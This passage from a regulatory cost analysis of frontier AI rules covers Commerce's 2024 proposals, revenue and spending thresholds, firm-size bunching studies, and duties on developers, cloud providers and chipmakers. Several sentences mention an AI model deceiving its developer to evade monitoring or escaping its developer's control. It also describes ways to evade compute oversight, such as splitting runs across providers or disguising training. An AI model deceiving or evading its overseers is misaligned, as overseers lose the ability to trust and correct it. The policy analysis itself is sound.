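Most of the gap between the low and high estimates comes from the number of companies. For the low estimate, Commerce identified 25 core providers and assumed that a fifth already had a suitable programme, which left 20. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 American companies that the Census Bureau classes as telecommunications resellers, because any of them could in principle resell cloud computing. Commerce acknowledged that most of them probably did not resell it. If only the 20 core companies had to comply, the total would be about $1.9 million even at the high cost per company.

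The estimated cost per company varies mainly because of two assumptions. A provider might need to check 100 or 1,000 new accounts a year, at about $39 each. It might update its programme once a year for $4,900, or three times a year for $13,200 each time. These two tasks make up 84% of the high estimate.

Very little of the estimated cost relates to AI. Reporting foreign customers' large training runs is part of a single task, which also covers handling paperwork from foreign resellers and accounts for about 9% of either total. The $171.7 million figure is therefore not a suitable cost estimate for a rule that would only require compute providers to report large runs.

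Break-even analysis would normally help here, because Commerce said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits. At the low total cost, the rule would break even if it prevented one $1 billion cyberattack every 3,600 years. At the high total, it would have to prevent one about every six years. Almost anyone would believe the rule could do the first, but many would doubt it could do the second, so the analysis can't show whether the benefits justify the costs until someone finds out how many resellers sell cloud computing.

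The range also straddles the $100 million threshold that now triggers a full regulatory analysis, though the high total was below the $200 million threshold in force in January 2024. Commerce's estimate of the government's own cost also needs correcting. It assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour, which comes to $1,023,000 rather than the $409,200 it reported.

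Industry objections went beyond the cost calculations. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effects on a wide range of businesses. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF supported the goal but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

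### What became of the two proposals

Neither proposal seems to have become a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the September proposal depended. The January proposal rested on both that order and an earlier one, 13984, which covers identity checks but not reports on AI training. In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, still listed the January proposal as not enacted. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* includes neither proposal among the actions that Commerce completed in fiscal year 2025.

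In January 2026 the House passed a related bill that would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to export-controlled technology through cloud services, as Latham & Watkins reported.

Because the rules never took effect, nobody can compare Commerce's estimates with actual spending. But in January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey on the same subjects to companies it had identified as developing large models. An agency writing a new rule could ask those companies how many hours the survey took, and their answers would be better evidence than either estimate.

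### European and state figures

The European Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. The estimate doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a cost of up to €400,000, but only for "some types of AI systems", so an agency shouldn't treat that figure as the cost of the general-purpose duties either.

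State legislatures usually attach a fiscal analysis to a bill, mainly to estimate what the bill would cost the state. A fiscal analysis of SB 53 or the RAISE Act can therefore help a federal agency estimate its own staffing and enforcement costs, but not what developers would pay.

The state laws matter more for deciding which costs are new. CSIS found that SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as signed, don't require an outside audit, but Illinois's SB 315 does. If the governor signed it, the baseline already includes much of the cost of an annual federal audit for companies that Illinois covers. If not, nearly all of that cost is new, except for companies that already pay for audits voluntarily.

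### Fixed and variable costs

To compare cutoffs, an agency needs to separate the costs that each company pays once from those it pays again for every model. If F is a company's yearly fixed cost and v is the cost of each covered model, then

total cost = F × number of companies + v × number of models

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the framework, the yearly audit and registration are mostly fixed costs, and each model's report is a variable cost. In the January 2024 proposal, designing the programme was a fixed cost and the $39 check on each new account was a variable cost. BIS gave only a total for the September reports, so the split between fixed and variable costs is unknown.

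Audits involve both fixed costs and costs that grow with the number of models. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, which are a fixed cost. They also recommend extra reviews after major events such as a new release, so this cost rises with each model. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best of current practice. The second, which they recommend soon for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's word. The top two aren't yet feasible. An agency therefore has to specify the level of assurance before it can estimate the cost of an audit.

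In an invented example, ten auditors who each work 1,000 hours at $300 an hour cost $3 million. The table compares this with the official figures, using the rental costs of $140 million for a 10^26 run and $14 million for a 10^25 run.

| Cost | Amount per company | Share of a 10^26 run | Share of a 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 reports, shared by 15 companies | $39,000–$52,000 a year | 0.03–0.04% | 0.3–0.4% |
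| January 2024 identity checks (paid by compute providers) | $14,000–$93,000 a year | 0.01–0.07% | 0.1–0.7% |
| Highest EU figure, for some AI systems | €400,000, or about $460,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| Invented audit | $3 million a year | 2% | 21% |

The percentages depend on the cost of the run, which is uncertain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4 and puts a run of its generation at about 2 × 10^25 operations. At the same price per operation, a run five times as large, or 10^26 operations, would cost $205 million, which would reduce the shares in the third column by about a third. Falling chip prices would raise the shares. If a 10^26 run costs $42 million in three years, the same audit will cost 7% of that amount.

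On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 would have added ten companies and 31 models. If each company had a fixed compliance cost of $3 million a year, the ten companies would add $30 million a year. The 31 models would add as much only if compliance cost nearly $1 million per model. Miscounting companies would therefore probably affect the estimate more than miscounting models, unless the rule required expensive tests of every model.

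Companies may also turn some variable costs into fixed ones. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that people can't check AI systems by hand fast enough and that developers will have to automate compliance. Such software costs a lot to build but little to run on one more model, so automation would help a company that releases ten models a year much more than one that releases a single model.

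### What the estimates leave out

Paperwork is probably a small part of the cost of a rule. If a rule delays a finished model by a month, the developer has $140 million tied up in a product it can't sell. At a 7% discount rate, the delay costs about $800,000, at least 15 times what the September reports would have cost the same company in a year. Lost sales could be far larger, but an agency shouldn't count all of them as costs to society. If customers buy from a competitor in the meantime, much of the loss is a transfer between companies, which Circular A-4 treats separately.

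Neither Commerce estimate includes such delays. The September proposal had no approval step, so it might have caused few delays, but the licensing and pre-release testing in the bills of late 2026 could cause many. The estimates also leave out the cost of changes to the models, such as fixing a weakness that a report reveals.

Leaving out the cost of delays to the leading developers' models understates the cost of every option relative to having no rule. The omission has much less effect on the choice between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, because both cover those developers and most of the delay cost is the same under either.

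Abandoned projects affect the choice of cutoff. A $3 million audit is unlikely to stop a company from spending $140 million on a training run, but it might well stop one that planned to spend $14 million. Other companies might shrink their runs to stay just under the cutoff. Both responses lower a paperwork estimate because those companies file no reports, even though society has lost a model or got a weaker one. The estimate therefore understates the cost of a low cutoff.

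Averages taken from the leading developers can add to this bias, because many of them already write safety frameworks for California. A company that only the lower cutoff covers may not have one. Smaller companies can write shorter frameworks and have less for an auditor to inspect, which offsets some of the difference. An agency should collect separate estimates from companies that fall between the 10^25 and 10^26 cutoffs, because the lower cutoff adds their costs to the rule's total.

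## Studies of firms near size limits and what they imply for revenue exemptions

California and New York place their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The 2003 text of Circular A-4 tells agencies to consider different requirements for large and small firms where the expected costs or benefits differ, and notes that small firms may find compliance more costly when much of the cost is fixed. But it warns that it is inefficient to burden part of an industry more heavily "solely because it can better absorb the higher cost". OMB is concerned that such a rule can burden the most productive firms out of proportion to the damage they cause.

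Arguments for AI size tests often mix good reasons with one OMB rejects, that big companies can more easily bear the burden. Caputo, describing the case for rules based on large training runs, says they focus on big companies because those companies make the major advances and "can best bear" the burden. Under the Circular, the first reason may reflect a difference in benefits, but the second can't justify a heavier duty by itself. Neither can David Sacks's point that well-funded labs absorb costs more easily.

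The cost argument for a $500 million revenue line is weak at the usual American cutoff of 10^26 operations. Suppose the heavier duties cost each company $3 million a year, the same as the invented audit used earlier. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.6% of it on them and a company with $50 million would spend 6%, but society would give up $3 million of auditors' time in both cases. The percentage matters only if the duties make a small company close, shrink its research or abandon a model. As with the audit, that is unlikely at 10^26 operations and more plausible at 10^25.

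The benefits argument works for some harms, because revenue roughly tracks how many people use a product and a fault in a widely used model can hurt more people. Revenue is a poor measure of other dangers, since thieves can steal a model that has no customers, and a model can escape its developer's control before anyone sells it. Revenue also includes sales unrelated to AI, so a software company can exceed the threshold by selling accounting programs.

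A size test is also reasonable on administrative grounds, because the government has few people who can critically assess a safety framework and each additional company takes some of their time. An agency can count that time as a cost, but it would still need to show that revenue identifies the companies most worth reviewing.

### How bunching reveals the cost of a rule

When a duty begins at a fixed size, some firms stay just below that threshold to avoid it, which economists call bunching. To detect it, they count firms at each size, fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, and compare the curve with the actual counts near it. An excess of firms just below the threshold and a shortage just above it suggest that firms are limiting their size.

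Bunching can also put a price on the duty. Suppose each extra dollar of sales brings a company 30 cents of profit, and crossing $500 million brings $3 million a year of new duties. If the company would otherwise sell $505 million, staying at the line loses it $1.5 million of profit and saves $3 million. It stays. At $510 million the two amounts are equal. In general, firms have a reason to stay down if their sales would exceed the line by less than

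yearly cost of the duties / profit per extra dollar of sales

An economist who finds firms missing between $500 million and $510 million in revenue can infer from that gap that the duties cost firms about $3 million.

In France, many labour rules begin at 50 employees. Firms with at least that many must, for example, set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and draw up a plan before mass layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that the number of firms dropped sharply at 50 employees. They combined this pattern with a model in which better managers run larger firms, and estimated that the rules imposed a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

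In the model, the French economy loses 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lose most, and small firms gain because their larger competitors face the extra cost. These totals don't carry over to AI because they describe an entire labour market, and more than half of the larger figure comes from wages that can't adjust. The useful result is that a size limit can hold back productive firms and protect less productive ones, which is the danger that concerned OMB.

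Some of the French bunching may come from misreporting. Askenazy and colleagues (2022), writing for the Institut des politiques publiques, a Paris research institute, compared firms' self-declared headcounts with payroll records. The payroll records showed much less bunching at 49, so many firms seem to have under-reported their size rather than stayed small. Under-reporting does less economic damage than staying small, but it also means that firms escaped duties the law was meant to impose on them.

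Many disclosure and governance rules in American securities law also depend on a company's size, measured by its public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) studied several float thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012 and found significant bunching below them. From the amount of bunching, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. They also found that rising regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

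Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) studied the $75 million public float threshold, below which companies could put off an expensive review of their financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies with a reason to stay under it invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, put fewer shares in outsiders' hands and released more bad news than comparable firms. An agency that exempts small firms should count such changes as a cost of the exemption, even though they don't appear in compliance budgets.

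*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev 2010) estimates the effects of the review by comparing companies just above the same threshold with companies just below it. The review made reported earnings more conservative, as Congress intended, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

That is fairly direct evidence against imposing audits on small firms, but it is seriously limited because share prices reflect only benefits to shareholders. Investors gain from better accounts, so the price should reflect most of a financial audit's value. An AI safety audit would mainly benefit people who would otherwise die in an accident, and that benefit would hardly affect the developer's share price. Bunching has the same limitation, because it measures what managers will give up to avoid a rule but not whether the rule is worth having.

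### Whether small firms pay more per worker

Advocates of exemptions often say that compliance costs small firms more per worker. The best-known American figures come from *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (2010), which Nicole and Mark Crain wrote for the Small Business Administration. They estimated the annual cost at $10,585 per worker in firms with fewer than 20 employees and $7,755 in firms with 500 or more. But they based much of their national total on a comparison of countries' scores on an index of perceived regulatory quality, which is a weak basis for a dollar figure.

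*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2022) estimates the share of firms' wage bills spent on regulatory compliance. It uses detailed data on the occupations at American workplaces from 2002 to 2014, along with estimates of how much of each occupation's work is compliance. Compliance accounted for 1.34% of the average firm's wage bill. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell.

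Mid-sized firms therefore have the highest compliance costs relative to payroll. Existing exemptions probably explain part of the low share among small firms, while the largest firms can spread fixed costs over more employees. If the same pattern held for frontier AI, companies that had just lost an exemption would be the main concern.

Findings from firms near headcount limits may not hold for AI developers, because headcount is a poor measure of an AI developer's size. A lab with 200 employees can spend billions of dollars on chips, so a compliance cost that is very large relative to its payroll might be trivial relative to its computing bill.

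### How much of this applies to frontier AI

The French and American studies had large numbers of firms, but frontier AI might have only about 30 developers worldwide by 2028, based on the rough ratio of models to developers used earlier. If their revenues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $10 million and $10 billion, the expected number between $500 million and $510 million is about 0.09. No statistical method will detect bunching with so few firms, so an agency shouldn't take the absence of observed bunching as evidence that the revenue threshold is harmless.

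Fast growth makes revenue bunching less likely. A company whose sales triple every year goes from $490 million to $500 million in about a week, while one growing at 2% takes a year. If the fast-growing company held back a product to stay under the threshold, it would give up a whole year's growth to save $3 million.

Spending is easier to control. Suppose the heavier duties begin at $1 billion of AI spending over three years and cost $9 million over the same period. A company that expects $1.20 back for each dollar of research would give up as much as $45 million of research to avoid the duties. It could also try to reclassify the $45 million, as the French firms apparently did with workers.

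Exempting a single firm could also matter more under a frontier AI rule than under French labor rules. When a French manufacturer stays at 49 employees, the economy loses a little output and one workforce has no works council. A revenue exemption for AI companies could remove most of the rule's benefit if the one company below the line has the most dangerous model. An average across firms reveals little about that risk, so an agency has to look at each company that a size test would exempt.

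### The laboratory with no revenue

The research lab from the earlier comparison of the bills has spent $3 billion on AI over three years and trained a model above 10^26 operations, but it sells nothing. A revenue-only test like the one in the June House draft would exempt it from every duty. The lab could train the most capable model in the world, use it for research and leave it badly protected, without having to tell the government that the model exists. The exemption fails both of the Circular's tests, because the lab's $3 million compliance cost would be about 0.3% of its yearly spending and having no customers does not make its model safer.

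The July FRONTIER Act imposes only the basic duties on the lab, so until it releases a model it mainly has to report critical safety incidents. These include theft of the model's parameters, loss of control, and some cases of the model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Commerce could also use its emergency power to stop the lab from using or developing a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

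Both safeguards depend on somebody noticing the problem. Only developers in the higher tiers must have a safety framework explaining how they protect their models and identify incidents. A lab below those tiers must report a theft it discovers, but the bill doesn't require it to monitor for thefts, so a careless lab will have less to report than a careful one.

The report that the lab must publish when it finally releases a model may also contain nothing about catastrophic risk. The U.S. House bill requires the results of risk assessments conducted under the developer's framework, but a company in the basic tier doesn't need to have a framework. It can complete the report with the release date, languages and intended uses.

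The heavier duties take effect well after the first sale. Suppose the Act has been in force for more than a year and the lab starts selling on January 1, earning $10 million a month. Its revenue reaches exactly $50 million at the end of May, but the test requires revenue "in excess of" that amount. By the end of June it has $60 million, so it becomes a large developer on July 1 and has 90 days to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register. The public gets the framework about nine months after the product, and possibly years after the model first became dangerous.

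Congress could close the gap by dropping the revenue condition and keeping the spending one. This would add about $3 million a year in costs for one such lab. Using the earlier figure of $1 trillion for a catastrophe, the change breaks even if it lowers the annual probability of one by three in a million. That reduction is too small to measure, so a comparison with companies already in the large tier is more useful. If the framework and audit are worth $3 million at a company that spends $1 billion and sells a little, they are probably worth at least as much at one that spends three times as much and sells nothing.

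Replacing "and" with "or" would be a much broader change. Any developer above the compute cutoff with more than $50 million of revenue over three years would then count as large, however little it spent on AI. That would bring in established software companies along with the lab.

### Triggers based on research spending

A year before the FRONTIER Act, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that legal coverage should depend mainly on the company, and suggested research spending as the test. Ramakrishnan is at Yale Law School, and Ball joined the White House science office after writing the paper. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the $1 billion figure as an illustration.

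Part of their case is that training compute is becoming hard to define. It is unclear, for example, whether it includes a run that crashed and restarted, or all the later use of a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then training a new model below the cutoff. A legislature could settle each of these points, but states might settle them differently, and companies would have an incentive to structure their work around the rules.

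Their stronger argument is that a rule about a company's practices can cover risks that aren't tied to any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its security, or run hundreds of small models together to do what none could do alone. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, if one is a skilled agent and the other can explain how to make a pathogen.

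Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like drugs, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on processes around the model. A regulator can expect an approved drug to carry the same risk next year, but a bank's collapse can make a sound financial product risky overnight. A company-based rule also avoids arguments about when an altered model becomes a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on any significant capabilities it had found, and also whenever it made a major decision between those reports.

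The table applies four possible tests to the invented companies from the earlier comparison. The last column uses their spending in the latest year, which is $1.5 billion for the research lab, $700 million for the startup, $300 million for the software company and $8 billion for the leading developer.

| Company | Revenue over $500m a year | FRONTIER Act's large tier | Spending of $1bn over three years, no revenue test | Spending over $1bn in one year |
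|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Startup | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Software company | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Leading developer | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Switching from a revenue test to a spending test reverses which of the research lab and the software company is covered. This is a good reason to prefer a spending test, because spending is much more closely tied to the activity that creates the risk. The two spending tests give different results for the startup because $1 billion in one year is three times the annual rate of $1 billion over three years.

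A company could divide its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that American law already addresses this tactic in other fields. Banking rules take common control into account, labour law can treat linked businesses as a single employer, and bankruptcy courts sometimes combine the assets of related companies. They add that an attempt to hide a frontier company would be easy to spot because there are so few of them (five to ten in the United States, by their count). Their argument is convincing for splitting a company, but less so for shifting costs between categories inside it, which requires only accounting changes.

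Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. Dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier, who spend too little for any sensible threshold to cover them. Efficient open models already make this more than hypothetical. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because their models would pose new or greater risks, and that society should invest heavily in defences. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for regulating everyone else. An agency could partly answer the objection by keeping a compute or capability test for basic duties and using a spending test only for the expensive ones.

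They also expect a spending line to need fewer updates than a compute cutoff. It would, but the advantage is smaller than they suggest. On Epoch AI's figures, compute in the largest runs has grown fivefold a year while chips have delivered 49% more operations per dollar each year, so the cost of the largest runs has probably grown about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, cost rises tenfold in 23 months, compared with 17 months for compute. The more lasting benefit is to small firms. A startup will one day be able to afford 10^26 operations, which would put it over a compute cutoff set at that level, but a line set at a billion dollars of research spending would still cover only firms that spend that much.

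Spending tests can discourage safety work. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation towards its spending thresholds, so a developer at $990 million would cross the line by hiring a $20 million safety team. Excluding safety work from the total would remove that disincentive, but companies would then relabel ordinary research as safety research, and the two are often hard to tell apart. The safest compromise might be a modest allowance for outside evaluation and security contracts, which invoices can document.

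### Making the line less abrupt

A sudden increase in duties encourages bunching, so a rule can reduce the incentive by splitting one large jump into several small ones. The FRONTIER Act's three tiers do this to some extent. The rules for combining companies, averaging their figures and giving them time to comply also affect the incentive.

Without an affiliate rule, a company with high revenue could qualify its frontier lab for a revenue exemption by placing it in a subsidiary with no sales. The Act combines the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, but it defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a parent that owns the developer directly. This seems to be a drafting mistake, because direct ownership is the most common arrangement and the sponsors almost certainly did not intend to exclude it. A separate draft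 statute by Ball covers both direct and indirect control, and treats 25% of the voting interests as control. That percentage could determine whether a lab is exempt when its largest shareholder is a cloud company, because the shareholder's revenue would count as the lab's if its stake amounted to control.

The Act would also make it hard to check the affiliates of labs in the basic tier. Large developers must disclose their major owners when they register, but basic-tier labs don't register. Commerce would therefore have no routine way to learn that a lab belongs in a higher tier because of a wealthy affiliate.

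Averaging stops a company from gaining or losing duties because of one unusual year. Since 2020, France has applied many of its size-based duties only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five consecutive years, so a growing firm has little reason to avoid hiring a fiftieth employee. In AI, developers would release several generations of models during a five-year wait.

Even the FRONTIER Act's three-year total favours fast-growing companies. A company with steady sales reaches the top tier's $5 billion revenue threshold at $1.67 billion a year. If sales triple every year, the latest year makes up most of the total, and the company doesn't reach the threshold until it is selling about $3.5 billion a year. The same arithmetic applies to spending. The risks of fast-growing companies are changing most quickly, so a better test might cover a developer that exceeds either the threshold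 over three years or one third of it in the latest year.

A lower threshold for leaving a category than for entering it can keep companies near the limit from switching status repeatedly. American securities rules place a company in a stricter reporting class when its float reaches $75 million and keep it there until the float falls below $60 million. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold for entry and exit and recalculates status every month. A developer near $1 billion could therefore leave the large tier one month and return the next, although a 36-month total will usually change too slowly for that to happen often.

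The Act gives a company time to comply, allowing 90 days after it first qualifies as large, or until one year after enactment if that is later. Ninety days is short for a developer that has never written a framework, but a company can foresee spending $1 billion. An agency could therefore ask developers to give notice at, say, 80% of a threshold, which would cost almost nothing and make a long grace period unnecessary. If the Under Secretary raises a threshold, the change can't take effect for at least 180 days, so companies below the new threshold stay covered until then.

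### What the Regulatory Flexibility Act adds

The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to consider how their rules affect small businesses, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* lists it among the few statutes that directly require impact analysis. Unless the agency certifies that a rule won't have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities, it must describe the small firms affected, estimate their burden and discuss less costly alternatives, such as simpler reports or later dates, though it doesn't have to choose the least costly one. Agencies must also notify the SBA Office of Advocacy of draft rules likely to have such an impact, and if OIRA review applies, they must do so when they send the drafts to OIRA (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2023). Courts can review an agency's compliance with the Act, but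 not with Executive Order 12866.

The FRONTIER Act requires notice and public comment for its regulations, so the Regulatory Flexibility Act would apply to them. A lab with no revenue might then count as a small business. The Small Business Administration (SBA) sets a size limit for each industry, and its 2023 table put the limit for software publishers at $47 million in average annual receipts. A lab with no receipts could spend $3 billion and still fall under that limit, unless the SBA's affiliation rules tied it to a larger investor or it belonged to an industry whose limit counts employees.

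One or two such labs probably wouldn't be a "substantial number", a phrase the statute doesn't define, so a rule limited to new training runs above 10^26 operations would rarely need the full analysis. Startups that only buy access to a frontier model wouldn't change this, because courts count only the firms a rule regulates directly. Startups that fine-tune a frontier model might, because if the rule counts the original run's compute toward theirs, hundreds of small companies could become frontier developers. The agency would then have to analyse the effect on them before finishing the rule.

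## Evidence on regulating developers, cloud providers or chipmakers

Revenue and spending tests assume that the duties fall on developers, but an agency could place some on compute providers or chipmakers instead. The usual economic principle is to give a duty to the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. For example, a carmaker can prevent accidents by fitting better brakes at far lower cost than pedestrians can by keeping off the roads.

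Duties that reveal a risk without reducing it work best when they fall on a party that already has the information and has little reason to hide it. For example, banks report suspicious payments because they already see them and money launderers would not report their own.

The government also has to supervise whoever carries the duty. If n companies each spend c on complying, and the government spends s on supervising each one, then

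yearly cost = n × (c + s)

A duty on five companies can therefore cost less in total than the same duty on 500, even if each of the five spends much more. But the agency has to weigh that cost against what the duty achieves, and regulating a few companies achieves little if they know nothing about the danger.

| Party | Number to supervise | What it knows | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
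| Developer | Perhaps seven above 10^26 operations | The model's abilities, safeguards and training compute | Test, change or withhold the model | May gain by under-reporting |
| Compute provider | 25 core American companies, or over 1,800 with possible resellers | The customer, the chips and the hours used | Refuse a customer or cut one off | Can't see what the model can do |
| Chipmaker | A handful | The first buyer of each chip | Refuse a sale | Furthest from the model |

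### Developers

Only the developer can test a model thoroughly before release, train it to refuse dangerous requests, or postpone the release. If a law held compute providers responsible for their customers' models, the providers, who have less expertise, would have to require the same work from developers by contract and would raise their prices to pay for checking it. Almost any sensible version of the rule would therefore place safety duties on developers.

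The case for relying on developers to report their own compute is weaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary system, and finds that none established an independent technical way to verify the figures. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 could avoid every duty by reporting 0.9 × 10^26. If the rule is vague about whether to count compute used for restarted runs or synthetic data, the developer might be able to report the lower figure without lying.

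### What compute providers would have had to do

Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the government. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100 chips would reach that speed, and at 40% efficiency they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

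A developer could do the same run on 20,000 chips in five months without having to declare the cluster. The agency would have to lower the cluster threshold about tenfold, to 10^19 operations per second, to catch every 10^26-operation run that lasts up to nine months. It would also have to count linked sites together, because developers can spread a run across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023.

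Commerce's January 2024 proposal would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to identify their foreign customers and the real owners of their accounts, make their foreign resellers do the same, and certify their identification programmes to Commerce every year. A company that learned of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it. Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts for foreign people or countries linked to cyberattacks.

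This would have been a poor check on the leading developers, because a provider would have reported nothing about a 10^26 run by an American lab. The training reports also depended on what the provider knew, which would be very little if it didn't ask customers what they were doing.

California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers as well. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the cluster's operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to repeat the check for each further use on that scale, keep records for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. Only the shutdown requirement could have directly stopped a dangerous model.

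Neither SB 1047 nor the January 2024 proposal took effect. In November 2026, Commerce again targeted foreign customers, this time through export controls. BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

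| Measure | Who carries the duty | Whose computing it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster reports | Anyone with a large cluster | The owner's and its customers' | Revoked |
| January 2024 proposal | American compute providers | Foreign customers' | No final rule |
| SB 1047 | Operators of large clusters | Any customer's, above a set amount | Vetoed |
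| November 2026 export rule | Companies supplying or using controlled chips | Mainly Chinese-owned companies' | In force since November 19 |

The baseline for any new federal rule should include the November rule. Requiring licences for Chinese-owned companies' use of American chips would add little to that baseline, but requiring reports on American developers' training runs would be new.

### What a provider can see

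Compute providers already record each customer's chip types, hours of use, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now. The records don't show whether the resulting model can help someone build a weapon. To learn that, a provider would have to test the model, which is the developer's job.

Chip-hours give a rough estimate of training compute. Seventy million H100 hours amount to 10^26 operations at 40% efficiency, 5 × 10^25 at 20% and about 1.3 × 10^26 at 50%. A regulator could therefore use a provider's records to catch a developer that reported 10^25 operations for a run ten times that size, but not to determine whether a run was just above or just below the cutoff.

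The provider also has to tell training apart from other work. In one set of experiments that the same review describes, software using signals such as power and network traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. If one job in 100 is AI training, and the software is 95% accurate for both kinds of job, it will raise about five false alarms for every training job it correctly identifies. Checking chip-hours first would remove most of the false alarms, because hardly any customer uses 70 million chip-hours. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their training as other work.

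A customer can also divide a training run among providers in sequence. It can do the first third of the training with one company, copy the partly trained model to a second company for the next third, and finish with another. Each provider sees a run of about 3 × 10^25 operations.

To detect training runs split across cloud providers, an agency could set the reporting threshold for providers well below the cutoff for developers and add up each developer's reported use. With a threshold of 7 million H100 hours a year, a developer would need at least ten providers to hide a 10^26 run. But 7 million hours is only 800 chips running all year, and many ordinary AI businesses rent that many to serve their users, so a lower threshold also gives the agency more irrelevant reports to read.

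### Developers that own their data centres

Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, where there is no customer for a provider to report. A rule that covers only rented computing would therefore miss training by some of the largest developers. The cluster reports in Executive Order 14110 would have covered those data centres, but the owners would have filed the reports themselves, so they would not have been independent. Google also rents out computing and designs its own AI chips, so under a rule that placed duties on developers, cloud providers and chipmakers, it could supply all three reports.

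Outsiders can use electricity meters to see how much power a site uses, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. No published study measures how often power readings would raise false alarms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs nine and a half months for a run of 10^26 operations but only 29 days for one of 10^25, so satellites are a much weaker check on the 10^25 threshold.

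For American developers, hidden use of known data centres is probably a bigger problem than secret data centres. The locations of large data centres are widely known, but outsiders can't see what the owners are running inside. An auditor with access to a developer's training logs, power records and chip inventory could compare the three. This makes an audit more valuable for a company that owns its machines than for one that rents them.

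### Chipmakers and the December hearings

The chip industry is small enough for a government to supervise closely. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They wrote about international agreements that could let inspectors track every chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. A domestic rule could require much less, such as a report from chip designers on each customer that buys more than 20,000 advanced chips in a year.

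Such a report would show who could train a frontier model, but not who had done so. It would also not cover where chips went after resale. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to small and unknown owners. A five-month run of 10^26 operations takes 20,000 H100s, or about 0.1% of the 20.2 million.

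Export law already requires chipmakers to get licences for many foreign sales, and BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Manufacturers must also presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless the designer is approved or they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrowed the ways to rebut this presumption.

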